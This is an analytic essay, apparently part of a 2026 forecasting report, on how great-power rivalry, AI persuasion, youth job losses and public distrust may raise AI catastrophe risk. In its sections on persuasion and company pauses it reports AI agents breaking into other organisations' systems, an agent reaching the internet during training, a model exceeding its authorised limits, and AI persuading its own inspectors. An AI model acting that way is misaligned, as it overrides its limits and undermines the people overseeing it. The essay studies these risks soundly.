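Calculations of expected deaths can also make almost any danger look important if they assume a large enough disaster. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objected that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Righetti's own estimate of expected deaths with AI's help ranges from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, depending on a few assumptions about rare people and unprecedented events.

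The argument needs only a roughly correct probability. Suppose a government must choose between preventing AI-related accidents that kill 500 people a year and preventing a rise in the annual chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000. Preventing the rise saves more lives on average if the rise is larger than 0.5 percentage points. For an epidemic that would kill a million people, the threshold is 0.05 points. The median expert's estimate of a 1.2-point rise is well above both thresholds, but the fall in forecasts from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial shows that forecasters don't think AI has caused such a rise yet.

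## Whether conflict between states raises the risk

Some dangers from AI depend more than others on how governments treat each other. A terrorist can try to start an epidemic in peacetime, but rivalry between states could make developers test their models less for fear of losing a lead. It could also push armies to rely on AI before they understand its faults, or tempt a country that is falling behind to attack its rival's AI projects.

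### Why a race might shorten testing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

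Suppose two countries know each other's abilities and one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − d and win, which is worth almost s − d. Cutting corners pays whenever s is larger than d/e, so the most careful the leader can be without losing is

s = d/e (or 1, if d is larger than e)

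| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the formula, the leader's safety level halves if enmity doubles and the lead stays the same, but it doubles if the lead doubles. The formula therefore also supports the case for extending one's own country's lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on safety, while a country only a month or two ahead could not.

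The lead helps only if it is secure and the country uses it for safety rather than to go even faster. The AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the recipe for an American AI system, which would end the lead immediately. The United States may not be far enough ahead anyway. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model, the most dangerous situation is when one country has a narrow lead over a hostile rival.

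### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They describe their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The first column below shows country A's payoffs in their version. The second shows a new example, in which each country that races adds to the risk of disaster and so lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5.

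| What the countries do | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, with the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2.5 |
| Only B races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

With the added risk, A should hold back if B holds back and race if B races. On these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. The 50% threshold applies only to this example. But the example shows why trust matters much more once both sides accept that racing is dangerous than it does in the prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust would help.

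Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways a race could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. For example, an AI could escape human control, or the winner could use AI to dominate everyone else. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country with AGI could dominate the rest.

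Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs capable models to study, and perhaps to do some of the research, so slowing the race would also slow safety research. This is partly true, but it is a stronger reason to build capable models eventually than to build them before a rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They define racing strictly, as making speed the main aim of AI policy in order to get AGI first, and in 2025 they didn't believe the United States and China were doing this yet.

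President Trump's later statements sound closer to it. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He has also warned repeatedly that broad international rules could hold the United States back against China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

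Fear of losing the lead affects American policy, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes companies test less. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their riskier work after their models broke into other organisations' systems, which suggests that companies can pause even during a race. An American company's closest rival is usually another American company, so better relations with China might relieve only part of the competitive pressure.

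### AI in targeting and on drones

Armies use AI to recognise objects in drone footage, analyse intelligence and assess threats, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. A drone that can follow its target on its own for the last few hundred metres keeps working when the link fails, so jamming gives both armies a reason to let software control the end of the attack as well.

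In Gaza, the dispute has been about how carefully people check targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Its anonymous sources in Israeli intelligence said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, although they knew that roughly 10% of the names were wrong. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts check every target.

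If the sources were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were mistakes. A person approved each attack, but at three names a minute they can't have caught many of the mistakes. The number of deaths AI added is harder to estimate, because the army would also have bombed Gaza without it.

Armies are preparing to use more AI. In September 2026, the US defence chief Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If both sides think this way, each has a reason to give its officers less time to check decisions. Liao expects deadly AI mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He also says there are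 still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, which is a serious gap in the argument.

### Nuclear warnings in a crisis

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lapsed in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so much of this information was lost before the treaty ended. None of this involves AI directly, but it means each side knows less about the other's forces when it has to interpret an alarming signal.

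In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. People who want humans to stay in control of nuclear weapons often cite him.

An example with invented numbers shows why the same error is more dangerous during a confrontation. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In calm times, the chance of a real attack on a given day might be one in a million, so about 99% of alarms would be false and an officer should doubt any alarm. In a severe crisis, the chance might be one in 1,000, so about 91% of alarms would be real. A reasonable officer would then believe an alarm, which makes a false one much harder to recognise even though the system is no less accurate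 than before.

AI could make this better or worse. If it cut false alarms tenfold, it would remove most of the danger in the example. But nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack of the kind these systems are supposed to detect, so developers would have to train and test the AI on simulations, and it might fail in ways the simulations left out. Governments are cautious and slow about replacing nuclear warning systems, so AI in these systems is less likely to cause harm by 2031 than AI on ordinary battlefields.

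### Whether countries would sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any major power would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The three expected threatened states to begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and to physically attack data centres if necessary. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. They think it could keep the peace, because a country that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance.

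Whether a country attacks a rival's project depends on how dangerous it believes the project is. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the project will lead to its own defeat. An attack would cut this to 10% but add a 15% chance of a war that it considers equally bad. The total risk from attacking is then about 25%, so attacking looks better than waiting. Now suppose the rival convinces the country that the chance of defeat is only 15%, and that an attack would cut this to 5%. With the same chance of war, the total risk from attacking would be about 20%, so the country should wait.

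The example also shows how the standoff could fail. A missile launch is easy to see, but there is no clear sign that a project has become dangerous. If the next advance comes from better software, the rival may not need a new data centre. A country could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly, since it can destroy chips but not what researchers have learned. If each attack delayed a project by six months and carried a 2% risk of war, delaying it by two years would take four attacks, with a total risk of about 8%. A country that feared sabotage might hide its best project, and then fewer outsiders could check whether it was safe.

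The closest recent precedent is the attack by Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear programme in the summer of 2025. It shows that governments do use force to stop a rival's technology. But *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of geostrategists a few months later in which 85% expected at least one more country or territory to get nuclear weapons within ten years, and 66% of those named Iran. More than half of all respondents therefore expected Iran to get nuclear weapons despite the attack. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the case is weak evidence about whether China and the United States would bomb each other's data centres.

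Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as a danger, and think it especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. They also consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing. These positions are compatible, because a threat that could prevent a race when both sides understand it could also start a war if either side misunderstood it.

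### What American and Chinese experts expect

Aylward and colleagues surveyed 447 experts for the Atlantic Council in November and December 2025. The respondents came from 72 countries, but about half were American and roughly three quarters were over 50. The questions covered the ten years to 2036, so only about half of the period falls before 2032.

| Expected by 2036 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
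| At least one more country or territory has nuclear weapons | 85% |
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | 70% |
| AI matches or exceeds human abilities at any mental task | 58% |
| Another world war | Over 40% |
| A state or terrorist group uses a nuclear weapon | 22% |

These are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose that exactly 40% expect a world war, meaning they think it more likely than not, and the other 60% think it less likely than not. The average probability could be anything from 20% (if the first group says 50% and the second says zero) to 70% (if the first group is certain and the second says 50%). If the annual risk is constant, the chance within five years would be between 11% and 45%, a range too wide to be much use.

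The trend is more informative. The share expecting an attack on Taiwan rose from 50% to 65% and then to 70% in three successive surveys, though changes in the mix of respondents could explain some of the rise. The same experts were fairly hopeful about AI, with 56% expecting its effect on global affairs over the decade to be positive and 32% expecting it to be negative. Most of them evidently didn't think that a more hostile world would make AI a net danger.

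The Center for International Security and Strategy, a think tank at Tsinghua University in China, asked dozens of senior experts about the external risks to China in 2026. It ranked the risks by probability, severity, how far China could control them and how strongly they were connected. Tension over Taiwan came first, worsening relations with Japan second, the separation of Chinese and American technology third, and cyberattacks that use AI eighth out of ten.

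Both groups worry about Taiwan, but they blame different sides. The American survey asked whether China would attack. Tsinghua University's CISS blames Taiwan's leaders, American arms sales and Japanese involvement, and warns that the United States might deploy intelligent unmanned weapons near the island. Weapons that an American planner might see as a way to deter an invasion could look to a Chinese planner like preparation for war. AI makes this old problem worse if neither side knows what the other's machines will do in an encounter.

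The Chinese experts also predicted, fairly accurately, that the technology dispute would peak in the second half of 2026, around the American midterm elections.

### Export controls on chips

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met at a summit in Shenzhen.

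The controls on chip sales may protect the American lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He is defending his own government's policy, so his estimate isn't neutral. He also says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own. The controls may therefore matter less each year.

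In the race model, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity. If controls make the lead 50% longer and China 50% more hostile, safety stays the same. Nobody can measure enmity this way, but supporters of the controls need to establish that the lead grows proportionally more than the hostility. The effect of the controls also depends on what the United States does with the lead. Bessent wants American companies to stay ahead because he sees their models as the best defence against Chinese ones that hackers use. That is a reason to keep going fast, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leader to slow down at some point.

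### What the US–China talks have produced

Rivalry can also make governments more careful. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

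The White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it.

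The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how such a channel might help. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's admission that its own test was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, China might have spent those days wondering whether the United States was behind the attack. A phone call could have told China sooner, but only if the American government had known that OpenAI was responsible. Triolo therefore thinks that both governments first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

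A government that calls a rival to say an attack was an accident also has to be believed. A government that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing, so an honest one would need to show evidence, some of it secret. The rival also has to take the call. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

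The next exchange was due by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. It isn't clear whether the meeting went ahead, and the dialogue has no known result so far beyond the promise of the channel.

The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen. Xi called for cooperation against its safety risks and said it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President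 Biden that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes Bessent's version. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese account mentions human control but not military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The promise may not change much unless the two sides define involvement, because an officer who approved three names a minute would be "involved" in every decision.

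The talks are still useful, because regular contact makes it easier to explain an accident. The leaders met three times in 2026, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit their armed forces discussed how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026)). But the AI dialogue depends on the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new dispute over tariffs or chips could end both the truce and the AI dialogue.

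### What could happen before 2032

There is already pressure to develop AI quickly. Armies are using it too, and a war would speed up its military adoption. Covert sabotage of AI projects needs little more than the hacking skills states already have. Open attacks on data centres are less likely, because leaders would first have to believe that a rival was close to a decisive advantage. They could come to believe this within five years if the AI Futures Project is right about the pace of progress, but probably not if AGI is decades away. The danger of preventive war therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves, or at least on how fast governments think it is improving.

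Rising tension alone might not raise the risk sharply. Suppose the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.2% in peacetime and 5% in a year of war between great powers. If the chance of such a war is 2% a year, the average risk is about 0.3%. Doubling the chance of war to 4% raises the average to only about 0.4%, and even a fivefold increase to 10% raises it to about 0.7%, or 2.3 times the original. If war broke out, however, the risk that year would be 25 times its peacetime level. These numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, most of the extra risk from geopolitics comes from the possibility of war, so a forecaster who expects a sharp rise for this reason needs to say how likely such a war is.

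## Whether disinformation, job losses and distrust raise the risk

Social strain could make AI more dangerous even without a war. People who no longer agree on basic facts may ignore a warning about an epidemic, and people who have lost their jobs may elect a government that cares little about AI safety. Such strain can contribute to a sharp rise in danger by 2031 only if it gets worse and also makes serious harm from AI more likely. There is much better evidence on whether AI adds to the strain than on the strain's effects.

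### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to change their minds, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

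The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance of winning. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, compared with control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
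| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters.

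The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones, which adds to the concern about disinformation. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), so a persuader loses little by making false claims.

The fourth experiment involved real money. After a chat with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with the control group. AI has now clearly outperformed trained people at persuasion, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests.

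### From one conversation to an election

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

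Suppose a party could win a close election by gaining half a percentage point of the vote, and that each one-point rise in agreement produces a one-point rise in voting intention. If each conversation raised agreement by 12.9 points, the party would need to reach about 4% of voters just before polling day. If the conversations took place many months earlier, at 1.9 points each, it would need to reach about 26%. In a country with 30 million voters, even 4% is 1.2 million people, each of whom would have to spend a quarter of an hour chatting with the campaign's AI. Changing a vote may also be harder than changing an opinion on one policy.

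The participants were paid, and most people who get a political text message won't discuss it for 14 minutes. Political campaigns already send billions of these messages each election cycle. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun to use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports are evidence that the technique is used outside the laboratory, but not that it changed an election result in 2025 or 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study of 59 experiments on political advertising, which found small effects regardless of the message or the audience. To estimate AI's overall effect on society, researchers would also need to know how often it replaces other persuasion, since a voter who argues with a chatbot might otherwise have watched a misleading advertisement.

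Hundreds of millions of people use popular chatbots each week, a reach that campaigns lack. People sometimes discuss politics with them, and these conversations can shift views even when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade. The companies that build the models decide which positions the models will argue for, so a few companies could gain influence over many elections at once. But people could also become better informed if the chatbots give them accurate information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the study's human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

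### When persuasion needs to last only a few minutes

An effect that fades within months may be too weak to change a country's politics, but it is strong enough for fraud, because a scammer only has to convince the victim until the money leaves the account. A false rumour during a chemical leak could also do harm within an hour. For these harms, the 12.9 points matter more than the 1.9.

Persuasion could also weaken the checks on AI itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with goals its makers didn't intend could influence the people who inspect it. An inspector may talk to the same system every day, and nobody knows whether the effect grows with repeated conversations or whether people become harder to persuade. The experiments didn't test trained inspectors, who expect to be misled and can check what the system tells them. Persuasive AI could plausibly make other dangers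 worse in this way, but so far that is an inference from chats about British policy.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, which is roughly how many of a job's tasks a language model could take over.

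They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment for this age group in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

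The gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where people mainly use AI as an assistant.

The number of missing jobs is small compared with the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample would be missing (10% × 57% × 21%). Kasirzadeh's imagined path to collapse, by comparison, involves the loss of nearly 40% of jobs.

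### Whether remote work is to blame

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to blame AI for employers hiring fewer beginners. Most jobs that AI can do, such as programming and consulting, can also be done from home. Across occupations, the correlation between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work is 0.77. Remote work also gives employers a reason to avoid hiring beginners, who are harder to supervise and train from a distance.

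The researchers studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at AI alone, the junior share of new hires fell by about five percentage points in occupations with high exposure, relative to those with low exposure. They found about the same for remote work alone. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

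Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and most of their gap remained. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Difference in growth by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
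| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates together | −8.0 points |

The last estimate has a 95% interval from about −19 to +3 points, so it is compatible with AI having no effect. The adjustment for degrees makes the largest difference, but it is unclear why. Occupations with many graduates may be shrinking for some other reason, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In the second case, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

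The two teams also measured different things. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and show how employers divide new jobs between junior and senior workers. The payroll data run to June 2026 and show how many young people have jobs. If AI only recently became good enough to replace beginners, Lambert and Schindler would have missed much of the effect. They say that their results don't rule out a large effect of AI on employment.

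The timing of the fall in junior hiring gives evidence both for and against AI as a cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar argument. ChatGPT can't have caused that early decline. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and have fallen well below it since. The gap also kept growing between 2025 and 2026, which is harder to explain by remote work because most of the shift to remote work happened during the pandemic.

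### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If AI were shutting large numbers of young people out of work, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for such a rise in US survey data for June, July and August 2026. It compares those months with earlier summers because graduate unemployment is always highest in summer, by nearly two percentage points.

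They found no spike in 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who have no degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but they still found no significant increase. There was again some sign of a problem in occupations graduates could do from home.

These results can be consistent with a 19% gap in exposed jobs. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop is employed, although she may earn less and learn fewer of the skills she trained for. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in other occupations offset most of the losses. This suggests that young people are ending up in different work more often than out of work.

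Other recent data are mixed:

- *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data up to the first half of 2026, finds that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% over three years in the occupations where exposure to AI grew most. It rose by about 3% where exposure grew least. Among those without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15%, so the problem isn't confined to graduates.
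- Employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, according to a spring survey that *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites. The previous autumn, they had planned to hire 2.4% fewer.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment.
- In November, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviewed the conflicting results and concluded that both the size of AI's effect on junior jobs and the reasons for it remain unresolved.

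AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much. There is no sign of mass unemployment yet. That is less reassuring about 2031 than about 2026, because AI's abilities are growing quickly.

### What lost jobs might do to other dangers

Even large job losses would affect the risk of cyberattacks, epidemics or loss of control over AI only through how people reacted. Some unemployed programmers might turn to crime. Voters might choose leaders who promise to protect jobs by blocking imports, which could worsen relations between states. They might also demand limits on AI, which would slow its spread and reduce some of the danger. The employment studies measure jobs and hiring, not votes or crime, so they can't show which of these reactions is most likely.

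Jedlička points out that people also react to what they believe. Many recent graduates blame AI for their difficulties, even though economists are divided. If remote work is the main cause, these graduates may support measures against AI that do little for their job prospects. Lambert and Schindler see their finding as a reason for optimism, because companies can learn to train beginners remotely, whereas replacement by AI would require more drastic policies. In either case, political strain could grow if the public remains convinced that AI is responsible.

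### Public trust in AI

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 47,000 adults in 47 countries by University of Melbourne researchers. Only 35% of American respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 69% of Chinese and 74% of Nigerian respondents.

One survey can't show whether trust is falling, and low trust doesn't by itself make a country more vulnerable. An American who doubts an AI system's medical advice may get a second opinion, while someone who trusts it completely may take the wrong drug. A country whose public trusts AI more could therefore have more accidents if its people rely on AI for more important things.

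Distrust of AI also differs from distrust of institutions. A person who fears AI but trusts the government will probably support a strict regulator, while someone who fears both may object to a law that lets officials inspect private companies' computers, even one meant to prevent a disaster.

### Forecasts of democratic decline

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would rate as authoritarian in 2040. The index rates China and Russia as authoritarian today, but not the other eight: the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of those eight will join them, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

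The forecast runs nine years past the end of 2031. If each of the eight democracies has the same constant yearly chance of failing, independently of the others, a 25% chance that at least two fail by the end of 2040 implies only about a 5% chance that at least two fail by the end of 2031. If a single cause made two fail together, the chance by the end of 2031 would be about 10%. Both estimates may be too high, because the rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, which leaves little time for it to affect politics before 2032.

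It is also unclear how much of the 25% is due to AI. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same. That forecast is not comparable to the 25%, because it is a best guess rather than the chance of an unusually bad outcome. A forecaster could expect no change and still give a 25% chance of losing two democracies, whatever happens with AI. To isolate AI's effect, we would need the chance of the same outcome if progress is slow.

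The experts who expected more authoritarian countries argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. That would be a serious harm in itself, but the forecast doesn't cover whether it would also make other AI disasters more likely. The Bulletin's board thinks it would, because autocratic leaders are less accountable. An autocrat can more easily hide an accident from the public, but can also order a company to shut down a model without waiting for a court.

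### Whether distrust blocks rules or produces them

Distrust might prevent governments from agreeing on a response to AI, or it might push them into stricter rules. Evidence from the United States suggests that distrust does not automatically lead to stricter rules. The American public is much more doubtful about AI than the Chinese public, yet the Trump administration revoked an executive order on AI safety, and the president opposes broad international rules. Public doubt has evidently not outweighed the fear of losing to China. But this is one country under one president, and the same doubts might have more influence after an election or, as some of the panel's forecasters expect, after a serious accident.

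The evidence doesn't clearly favour either effect, and both could occur in the same country. Distrust of AI companies can build support for a law over several years, while distrust of officials can cause harm within days if people ignore an evacuation order or refuse a vaccine. Suppose a distrustful country has ten serious AI accidents a year, each of which kills five people. A strict law then cuts the number to six, but trust in officials falls further, so people ignore more warnings and each accident kills nine. Deaths rise from 50 a year to 54.

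Researchers could separate the two effects by following regions before and after the same AI accident. They would need to measure trust in AI companies and trust in officials beforehand, then record how quickly people followed emergency instructions and whether their representatives later voted for stricter rules.

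## Whether companies and governments can respond in time

Forecasters who agree that AI will soon be able to do great harm can still disagree about the danger because they expect different responses. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel think smaller disasters will lead to protective rules before any catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity. Others expect governments to act later, partly because governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. The experts in the Delphi study thought fairly ordinary measures could nearly halve some of the largest risks, so the danger depends a lot on whether anyone takes them before 2032.

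### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, in several cases after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Released it |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed |
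| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Started it |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks in summer | Announced the pauses on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Up to 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date given | Shelved it |
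| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still waiting in December |

OpenAI moved resources to safety work during the August pause, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again in September after an agent got onto the internet during training. It now trains its models on stored copies of web pages (The Hans India, *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI didn't withdraw the models it was already selling, and in early December it agreed to offer Astra to more developers, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (bdnews24, 2026).

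Most of these pauses lasted days or weeks, which may be long enough to repair a faulty test environment but probably not to solve a problem such as models pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

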